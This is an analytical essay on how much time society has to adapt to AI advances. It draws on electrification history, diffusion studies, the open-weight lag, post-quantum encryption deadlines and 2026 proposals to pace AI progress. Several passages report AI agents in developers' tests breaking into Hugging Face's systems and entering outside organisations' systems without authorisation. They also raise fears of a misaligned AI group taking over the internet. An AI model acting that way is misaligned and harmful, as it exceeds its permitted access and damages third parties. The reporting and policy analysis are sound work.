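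At first, factory owners replaced only the engine, using a large electric motor to turn the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

In the 1890s, some firms adopted group drive, in which they divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, used 43 such motors. One workshop could shut down without stopping the others. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

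Finally, firms removed the shafts and put a motor on each machine. This took five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, while a shared motor only had to cover the group's average load plus a safety margin. But firms could now arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead. Manufacturers reported 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. These figures may be too high, because F. B. Crocker, who collected them in 1901, had co-founded a company that made electric motors, and firms with disappointing results had less reason to report them.

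Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives the sources of power by year, along with indexes of productivity in which 1879 equals 100:

| Year | Steam engines' share of power | Electric motors' share | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 78% | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 81% | 5% | 146 | 70 |
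| 1909 | 65% | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 39% | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 16% | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 28% in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. Output per unit of capital, which had fallen for four decades, rose by half in a single decade. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute this change to a new type of factory, built around electric power, that saved both capital and labour. But the labour market and the wider economy also changed after the First World War, so electrification probably doesn't explain the whole surge.

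### Why it took four decades

*The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* revisits David's main explanation, that it didn't pay to scrap factories that still worked. Suppose a steam-powered factory costs $100 a day to run and an electric one costs $80, and that building either kind adds $30 a day in capital costs. A firm that needs a new factory will choose electricity, because the total is $110 a day rather than $130. A firm that already has a steam factory has spent that capital, so switching would mean paying $110 a day instead of $100. It therefore keeps the steam engine until the building or machinery wears out.

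Electric power was also still being developed. David (2000) notes in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that the main components of a universal supply system were not in place until around 1902. The real price of power fell by 1.3% a year in the decade before that, by 6.8% a year in the decade after, and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. An owner who waited from 1902 to 1920 paid about four fifths less for each unit of power. This part of the delay fits Patel's view that people blame slow adoption of AI when the technology can't yet do the job well enough.

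The rest of the delay came from adapting. Engineers had to learn to design single-storey plants around the flow of materials, managers to reorganise departments, and workers to learn new jobs. People spent much of the forty years building electric factories and learning to use them, so society did not have all that time to prepare for them.

Even without these obstacles, the largest gains would have come late. Suppose that a new method saves a fraction s of the inputs needed for each unit of output, and that a share f of all output uses it. The average input per unit is then 1 − sf, so productivity is 1/(1 − sf), and it grows at the rate

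s × (yearly rise in f) / (1 − sf)

If adoption follows a symmetrical S-curve, it rises fastest at 50%. Productivity growth peaks slightly later, at about 54% adoption for a method that saves 25% of inputs, because the inputs needed per unit of output keep falling as adoption rises. At 5% adoption, roughly where factories stood in 1899, productivity grows only a sixth as fast as at the peak.

David made the same point, but he warned against using the electrification curve to predict how computers would spread, because their spread depended on business and policy decisions that nobody had yet made. The S-curve is also only an approximation. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that technologies don't follow the standard S-curve when researchers measure how much people use them as well as how many people have them.

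### Investment that the statistics leave out

Official figures can make the early years of a new technology look less productive than they are. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) attributes this to the investments firms have to make in new processes, training and other things that national accounts mostly fail to record as capital.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm moves 10 of them to redesigning the work around a new machine, and output drops to 90. Measured output per worker falls by 10%, even though the 10 workers are building something that will be useful for years. When the redesign is finished, all 100 return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28%, but part of that gain is a return on the earlier year's redesign work, which the accounts never recorded as an investment. Plotted over time, measured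 productivity dips and then rises, in the shape of a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for this hidden investment in computer hardware and software, American productivity was 15.9% higher than official measures by the end of 2017. Their 2018 working paper put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004. Official figures would therefore have missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year between those dates. Nobody can observe the hidden investment directly, so the researchers infer it partly from firms' stock-market values, which also reflect market power and investors' hopes.

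If a government waits for productivity to rise before it retrains workers or changes the law, many firms will already have reorganised. Acting during the dip is also difficult, because a useful technology in its early years can produce the same flat figures as a useless one. David, who had explained the slow productivity growth of the computer age in a similar way, stressed that firms can also spend years on changes they later abandon.

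### Is four decades typical?

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though this varied widely between technologies and countries. Newer technologies spread faster. The paper's 2008 version gave an average of 47 years. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a later study from the World Intellectual Property Organization, found an average of 41 years across 31 technologies, with more digital and energy ones among them.

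These averages are close to the time that electric power took to transform American factories, but they measure something different. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri explain the distinction in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2018). They start from one common curve of how use grows after a technology arrives, and fit it to each country with two adjustments:

use at time t = F(t − D) + I

F is the common curve, D is how many years after its invention the technology reaches the country, and I is how intensively the country uses it compared with others. The 45-year figure is an average of D. Electric power reached American factories about a year after it went on sale, so D was close to zero for the United States, and F accounts for the further 36 years it took to drive half of the machinery. Comin and Hobijn's average therefore mostly reflects how long inventions took to reach other countries,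 and is a poor guide to how long people in the country that develops a technology will have before it is widely used.

It also doesn't show when poorer countries catch up. In the World Intellectual Property Organization's study, developing economies used technologies about half as intensively as advanced economies did. But Comin and colleagues found that gaps in use closed three times as quickly for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

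It is harder to tell whether technologies now also spread faster within a leading country. Computers provided about 0.5% of the services of American business equipment in 1979 and, by David's extrapolation, about 38% in 1997. Electric motors took 25 years to make the same climb in factories, seven years longer. David thought it fairer to count only the motors that drove machines on the factory floor, because those raised productivity. Their share grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, and computers' share grew by 26.4% a year, so on that comparison computers spread at almost the same rate as electric motors had at a similar stage.

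### Sixty years with little gain for workers

During the British industrial revolution, most workers waited decades for higher living standards. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) calculated that output per worker rose by about 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by about 12%. The gap was especially wide in the later part of the period. *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income* (Allen, 2005) found that output per worker rose by 37% between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated.

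Technology kept advancing during the pause, while workers' gains stalled. In Allen's account, new methods raised the demand for machinery and buildings, the profit rate doubled, and owners reinvested their profits. By the middle of the nineteenth century, there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, and wages began to rise with productivity. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. But someone who started work in 1780 had probably died before these gains arrived.

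Historians disagree about how large that cost was. Estimates of real yearly earnings depend on money wages, consumer prices and days worked, and the records for all three are patchy. Gregory Clark built a series in which real wages rose considerably faster. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf objected that most estimates multiply a day's wage by an assumed number of working days, although the working year was getting longer. If they are right, yearly incomes grew more than Allen's figures suggest, though part of the increase came from working more days.

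Nicholas Crafts accepted that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy with their earnings, but he disputed Allen's explanation. If a single price index applied to both wages and output, Allen's figures would mean that labour's share of income fell by 23%, for example from 60% to 46%. Crafts found that it changed little. Workers' purchasing power could lag behind output while labour's share stayed nearly the same because workers didn't buy the same mix of goods as they produced. For example, if money wages rise by 40%, the average price of the country's output stays the same, and workers' food, rent and clothing become 25% more expensive, real wages rise by only 12%. But wages measured against the price of output rise by 40%, nearly as much as output per worker.

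Crafts concluded that modest productivity growth held back both wages and output during Engels' pause, and that the period is not an example of fast labour-saving technology sharply cutting labour's share of income. That weakens it as a precedent for workers losing income to machines. The pause is still evidence that decades of gradual change don't guarantee that most people will be better off by the end.

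Electrification is a better example of technology reducing labour's share of income. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) compares manufacturers in North Carolina in the early 1900s. Those that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not, and their average wages rose. But skilled workers gained more than others, and labour's share fell. The paper attributes delays in adoption partly to the need for better power transmission and financial markets. Because these delays had nothing to do with protecting workers, there was no particular reason for them to last until workers were ready.

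### Are the great transitions getting faster?

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson divided the past two million years into three eras, each with its own steady rate of exponential growth. In the round figures he later used, the world economy doubled about every 225,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. The shifts between eras also became quicker. Farming took thousands of years to replace hunting across most of the world, while industry transformed the leading economies in a century or two.

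Economic growth has sped up while human generations have stayed about the same length, so each generation has had more to adapt to. Over 25 years, the farming economy grew by about 2%, too little for most people to notice, while the industrial economy more than triples. The shift to farming multiplied the growth rate by about 250, and the shift to industry multiplied it by about 60. A third shift of similar size would reduce the time the economy takes to double from 15 years to somewhere between three weeks and three months, leaving almost no time for laws or schools to respond.

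Hanson called this only weak evidence that such a shift might come. He had just two shifts to generalise from, and his figures for early output are guesses based on very little evidence about population. He also chose the eras after seeing the data, and a single curve with a continuously rising growth rate passes near many of the same points. Two examples can't establish when a third shift would happen, how fast it would be, or whether it will happen at all.

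These histories don't show that a pause naturally follows an advance. Electric power kept getting cheaper while most factories still ran on steam, and British industry kept adding machinery throughout Engels' pause. The AI winters began when sponsors and customers decided they weren't getting enough for their money. Electricity was adopted slowly because working equipment was too valuable to scrap, power lines and finance were lacking, skills were scarce, and reorganising factories took time. A later technology will give society a similar amount of time to adapt only to the extent that it faces similar obstacles.

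## Is there still time to adapt between an AI advance and its effects?

The best-known argument that society still has time is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they still expect AI to bring substantial change. But they expect people and organisations to set the pace of that change, as they did when factories took four decades to switch to electricity.

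In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the process into stages. Invention produces a new method, such as large language models. Innovation turns the method into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion starts when some people use the products, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves, and continues as everyone else changes how they work. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. Where mistakes have serious consequences, Narayanan and Kapoor expect use to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions, organisations and regulators limit how fast it spreads.

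Their essay cites an American survey in which 40% of adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but people used it in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If AI makes each of those hours 25% more productive, overall productivity rises by 0.1 to 0.9%.

Critics replied that AI was already spreading much faster than electricity had. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander and his co-authors pointed to professionals who use chatbots without waiting for their employers' approval. A later critique, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), repeats several of their arguments with another year of evidence, and suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be why it is popular, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

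Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 response, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argued that their critics confused deployment with diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion requires those people to change what they do. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users used a reasoning model on a given day before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, although OpenAI had released its first one almost a year earlier. The share rose to 7% within days of GPT-5's release because it could switch to reasoning by itself. Users' slow learning had caused much of the delay, and automatic switching removed part of it.

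### Fast use and slow effects

In November 2025, 18% of American firms said in a Census Bureau survey that they used AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share had risen to 22% by July 2026. ChatGPT reached about 1.2 billion weekly users, or one person in seven worldwide, less than four years after its launch.

If the share of firms using AI keeps rising by four points every eight months, it will reach half in early 2031. An S-curve through the same two figures reaches half in late 2029. Electric motors took ten years to go from 25% of American factory power to 53%, so AI would be spreading at least twice as fast. But the comparison overstates how quickly AI is spreading, because a firm counts as a user however little it uses AI, while the figures for motors measure the share of power they supplied.

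By Todd's figures, the leading AI companies' combined revenue was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026, or fourfold over eight months. The share of American firms using AI rose by only about a fifth over a similar period, so most of the extra revenue must have come from firms that already used AI, from consumers, or from abroad. AI revenue can grow quickly because a few customers buy a great deal, even while most firms still use none.

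Heavier use of AI has not yet affected profits at a larger share of firms. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This doesn't rule out growing benefits, because a firm whose gain rose from 1% to 10% of profit would be counted the same way in both years. But the flat share suggests that many firms were still paying for experiments.

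In software development, some of the gains from AI are lost between writing code and getting it to users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). A release also requires deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing the product, and AI may not have sped up those steps nearly as much.

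A simple model gives a sense of the size of this bottleneck. Let c be the share of the work behind a release that consists of coding. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, then

releases compared with before = 1 / (1 − c + c/2.8)

A 30% rise in releases implies that c, the share of release time spent on coding, is about 36%. Even if coding took no time at all, releases would rise by only 56%. The true share could be quite different, since 180% was the largest effect measured and more coding activity doesn't always mean more useful code. The downloads suggest that demand is also a limit, because people have only so much use for new software, however easily developers can make it.

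Use of AI can spread quickly while its economic effects lag. A person can try a chatbot within a minute on a phone they already own. To profit from it, a firm has to change who does what, which may lower its output at first, and then find customers for whatever extra it can produce.

These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the economy changes slowly, though two years of data can't confirm a forecast about decades. They are also consistent with Patel's view that much of the delay comes from abilities AI still lacks. An AI system that could write, review and test code would remove much of the bottleneck in software, even if firms adopted new tools no faster than they do now.

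### Effects that need no wide adoption

Wages and economic growth depend on how much AI most people use. The risk of a serious attack depends on whether anyone both can and wants to carry one out. If each person with access has a small, independent chance p of doing so, the chance that at least one of N people does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each user of an AI system has a one in ten million chance of using it to carry out an attack. With 1,000 users, the chance of at least one attack is 0.01%. With a million users it is 9.5%, and with 100 million an attack is almost certain, even though the average user may still use AI only to rewrite emails. This calculation assumes that users act independently, which isn't true of real attackers, but it shows why access can matter long before most people use AI heavily.

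An AI model can harm outsiders before any customer has decided to use it, and without anyone intending harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations without authorisation during misconfigured tests. Slow adoption by businesses didn't prevent these breaches, because the agents were running in the developers' own evaluations. The incidents don't show that AI agents could do damage on a national scale.

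AI can also speed up AI research inside a company long before the public can use the model. Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario AI 2027 describes AI quickly automating AI research. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. They also agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Their main disagreement is therefore about how soon such AI will exist.

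To counter misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend placing most defences outside the model. For example, software companies can fix weaknesses before attackers find them, and laboratories that make DNA to order can check their customers' orders. These defences take time, so it matters how long defenders have between learning that an attack is possible and facing many people who can attempt it.

### The adaptation buffer

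When a leading developer first reaches a new AI capability, few others can match it. The cost then falls, competitors catch up, and eventually almost anyone can have it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, called the time before a capability becomes widely available the "adaptation buffer". She argued that governments can't stop the spread for long without intrusive controls on computing, so they should use this time to prepare.

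The lag between the best AI models and the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is a rough measure of how long society has to adapt. Developers can't withdraw open-weight models or see how people use them, and users can train away their safeguards. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

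The best ECI score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a four-month lag puts open-weight models nearly five points behind. By Naam's rule of thumb, they can handle software tasks about half as long as the leading models can. If the leaders start improving twice as fast and open-weight models stay five points behind, the time to prepare before open-weight models match a leading model shrinks to about two months.

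Society may have more time to adapt to capabilities that take a lot of inference compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, and cite an average price decline of thirteenfold a year across several benchmarks. An attack that costs $100,000 to run today would cost $1,000 after about 3.3 years at the slower rate, or 1.8 years at the faster one. That delay protects people from attackers who have little money, but not from governments, which can pay the full price immediately.

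Developers can also lengthen the buffer by keeping a model to themselves. If a company has a dangerous capability for three months before it releases the model, and open-weight models follow four months after the release, defenders could have seven months to prepare. But they can use the first three only if the company tells them what it has found. Mowshowitz warned in December 2026 that some unexpected AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences if American companies' closed models had no large lead.

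### Laws and large organisations

Four to seven months is very little time for a legislature. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models while still negotiating. Most duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

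The first postponement alone lasts 16 months, four times the overall open-weight lag. If task lengths double every four months, models will complete tasks 16 times as long by the end of it. But the buffer is the wrong standard for most of these rules, because they cover uses that spread as employers, banks and manufacturers adopt AI, and those organisations are slow too. The postponement gives them time to comply, but it leaves people with less protection if an early adopter treats them unfairly in the meantime.

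### The hurry to replace encryption

Encryption is a harder case, because one discovery can weaken many systems at once. Websites, banks and governments rely on public-key cryptography, which is secure only if some mathematical problems take too long to solve in practice. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind older systems, including the widely used RSA. Post-quantum cryptography replaces those problems with ones that should be hard for both quantum and ordinary computers.

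Governments had begun the replacement well before AI became part of the argument. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, eight years after it started the project. Federal News Network's *White House to require post-quantum encryption plans from agencies* (2024) gives an official estimate of $7.1 billion for moving federal systems to post-quantum encryption between 2025 and 2035, excluding classified systems. President Biden had set the 2035 goal in May 2022, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Pushing Agencies for ‘Quantum-Readiness’ Roadmap*.

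President Trump brought the most important deadlines forward in June 2026. Under the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), agencies have to protect the exchange of encryption keys in their most sensitive civilian systems by the end of 2030, and digital signatures by the end of 2031. The order cites the threat from quantum computers as the reason for the change and does not mention AI. *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), from the White House budget office (OMB), calls for agencies to remove as much of the quantum risk as is feasible by the end of 2030, which allows some systems to miss that deadline.

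AI became an official reason for urgency on 2 December 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement. It said that AI companies had reported discoveries that affect the security of some encryption "currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies didn't identify the affected systems, but said these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They expect criminals and hostile states to gain similar AI capabilities, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), and want to strengthen digital infrastructure before that happens, which in effect makes Toner's proposal government policy.

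The NSA's announcement, published the same day, was more alarming, describing a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then backed the call for a faster move, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been briefed on something he couldn't yet describe in full. Reuters could not reconcile the government's two assessments in its report, which Cyprus Mail published as *Tech giants issue urgent warning over AI threat to encrypted data* (2026).

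The only relevant public discovery came from Anthropic. On 30 November it published four papers on the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, using results from unreleased Claude models. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic said the method did not break either standard in practice but left the company "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. Cloudflare called the research purely theoretical.

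These papers are an odd reason to hurry, because ML-KEM and ML-DSA are the systems the government wants everyone to adopt. Cyprus Mail reports that some cryptographers therefore suspected a further, undisclosed discovery. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that one security executive attributed the urgency to a rumour that AI had cracked a common form of RSA. Nobody had confirmed the rumour by 3 December. The joint statement doesn't settle the matter, because its phrase "currently in use" describes both old and new methods.

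A procurement deadline may also explain part of the timing. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for American national security systems has to use quantum-resistant methods, and Otto notes that the NSA's advice arrived 30 days before that date. Quantum computers were the original reason for replacing encryption and for the 2030 deadline. Discoveries by AI companies were a stated reason for the warnings in December, but the public doesn't know how serious those discoveries were, or how much AI contributed to any that remain secret.

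### Why a distant threat can be urgent

The government's two assessments can both be true. The mathematician Michele Mosca gave a simple rule for deciding when to replace encryption. Let S be the number of years for which data must stay secret, M the years needed to replace the old system, and T the years until someone can break it. Some data will be exposed if

S + M > T

An agency that must keep records secret for 10 years and needs four years to replace its encryption needs 14 years before that encryption is broken. It has a year to spare if the break is 15 years away, but it is four years short if new mathematics brings the break forward to 10 years away. In that case, even if nobody can read its data today and it starts replacing the encryption now, it can't protect all its records for the full 10 years.

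The rule matters because attackers can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later, and the NSA believes they are already collecting it. Better encryption next year can't protect messages an attacker copied this year, so the useful part of the adaptation buffer for those messages ended when the attacker copied them.

Some organisations can change quickly. A little over two years after NIST published its post-quantum encryption standards, Cloudflare reported that 73% of the human traffic reaching its network already used this encryption, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. A few companies control most browsers and large networks, so they can switch billions of connections through software updates.

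Old equipment takes much longer to update. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NSA considers some cryptography inside devices especially hard to update, and that operators may have to replace the hardware. Many organisations don't know where they use vulnerable encryption, so they must first make an inventory. Britain's cybersecurity centre asks large organisations to plan their updates by 2028 and finish them by 2035.

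The end of 2030 is 49 months after the December warning, or seven to twelve times the lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks. If an AI model found a practical way to break widely used encryption, and open-weight models could repeat it after the usual lag, many institutions would still be making their inventories. Keeping the method secret might delay others, although anyone who heard that AI had found one would know it was worth looking. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Encryption could be an exception, because a theoretical weakness may be harmless for years, until one more improvement makes an attack practical against every system that shares it.

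### Where delay still protects

How much time society has depends on what must happen after the advance before people feel its effects:

| Effect | What has to happen after the advance | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Higher productivity or job losses across the economy | Firms adopt AI and reorganise work | Years |
| Automated decisions in medicine, lending or hiring | Organisations trust the system, and regulators permit it where the law requires | Years, with early exceptions |
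| Cyberattacks using free models | Open-weight models catch up | About 4 to 7 months |
| Attacks too expensive for most people | Running costs fall | Perhaps 2 to 3 years for a hundredfold fall |
| Attacks by a rich state, or accidents in a developer's own tests | Nothing further | None |
| Faster AI research inside a company | The company's own staff use the model | Weeks or months |
| Decryption of data that attackers have already copied | Someone makes the attack practical | Unknown, and better encryption comes too late |

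Delay still protects workers, schools and employers, since a worker whose employer needs three years to reorganise has time to retrain. But AI will keep improving during the delay, whereas an electric motor did much the same job for the last factory to adopt it as for the first. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, an employer that takes three years to adopt it will be installing systems that can complete tasks about 500 times as long as systems could when it began. Its workers will have known for three years that change was coming, but will have had much less notice of which jobs the new systems could do.

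## Can a deliberate slowdown replace a natural pause?

If neither slow adoption nor a stall in research gives society enough time, developers and governments have to create that time by slowing AI's improvement, which people in the industry call pacing. The blogger Noah Smith writes in his introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement* that slower development could allow time for other precautions, such as better security around biological laboratories and better alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend).

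### The six-month pause of 2023

The idea became widely known in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted laboratories to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July. No leading developer agreed to the pause, and no government imposed one.

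The best public models then barely improved for 11 months anyway, nearly twice as long as the pause the signatories had asked for. But developers kept training successors during that time, which the signatories had wanted them to stop doing.

Later that year, Alaga and Schuett, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a narrower scheme in *Coordinated pausing*. A developer would pause only when a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would then pause related work, and all of them would resume once they had adequate safeguards.

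Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. This argument is reasonable for alignment research but applies less well to legislation, since the EU was still negotiating its AI Act in 2023 and could have used the extra time.

### What the industry asked for in 2026

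On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wanted to be able to slow down later, which they thought no company or country could do alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a pause.

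OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. In its endorsement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

Six weeks later Amodei argued that the time had come. He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had shown what a badly aligned group could attempt. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

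1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and OpenAI followed.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to check that each side complies.

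Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. For the third step, Amodei suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He compared this limit to the SALT treaties, which capped nuclear missiles during the Cold War.

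Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. The size of the slowdown needed for this depends on how far away those levels are. If developers would reach a capability in D months and cut their pace to a fraction s of what it was, the time gained is

extra time = D × (1/s − 1)

| New pace, compared with the old | Gained if the capability is 6 months away | Gained if it is 24 months away |
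|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.7 months | 2.7 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 24 months |
| 33% | 12 months | 48 months |

Delaying a capability that is one year away by another year requires halving the pace of progress, and delaying it by two years requires cutting the pace to a third. If METR's estimate is right that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, halving it would only return the company to roughly its pace before October 2025. The table also shows that the same slowdown gains four times as much time if developers begin it when the capability is 24 months away as when it is six months away.

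### Sixty to ninety days between generations

On 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists five proposals. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

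The waiting period is the most direct limit on speed, but its effect could be modest. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and each one makes research 20% faster. With no wait, research runs at 1.2 times the previous pace for all four months. With a 90-day wait, it runs at the previous pace for three months and at 1.2 times that pace for one, an average of 1.05. The 90-day wait slows research by about 13%, and a 60-day wait slows it by about 8%. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day trial period, which would slow research by about 2% on the same assumptions.

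Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objected that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. The example supports him, because each new model still speeds up research, though after a delay. But the delay gives people a chance to find a model's faults before it helps design the next one. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that such checks work, because nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model will become. They fear that official approval would make unsafe development look safe.

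### A limit based on prediction

A speed limit needs a measure of speed. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one that companies already use internally. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested tracking how well a model predicts text after pretraining and before RL. For a text of n tokens, let p₁ be the probability that the model gave to the first token that actually occurred, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Then

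log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, its log-perplexity is 0.92. Its perplexity, for which lower is better, is e raised to that power, or about 2.5, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measured its models on code from its own internal collection that it had kept out of training. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* give the main values. The second column assumes natural logarithms, as is usual:

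| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further advances, of a kind OpenAI cannot predict |

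Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a level, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not go past it until they reach a safety milestone. One such milestone is a replacement for today's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

As a basis for a limit, perplexity has an advantage over training compute, because it also falls when better algorithms or data produce a stronger model from the same chips. The perplexity of OpenAI's models fell much faster in 2026 than before. The company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automated research. Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data to measure with. If the acceleration is real, OpenAI's recent gains did not come from RL alone.

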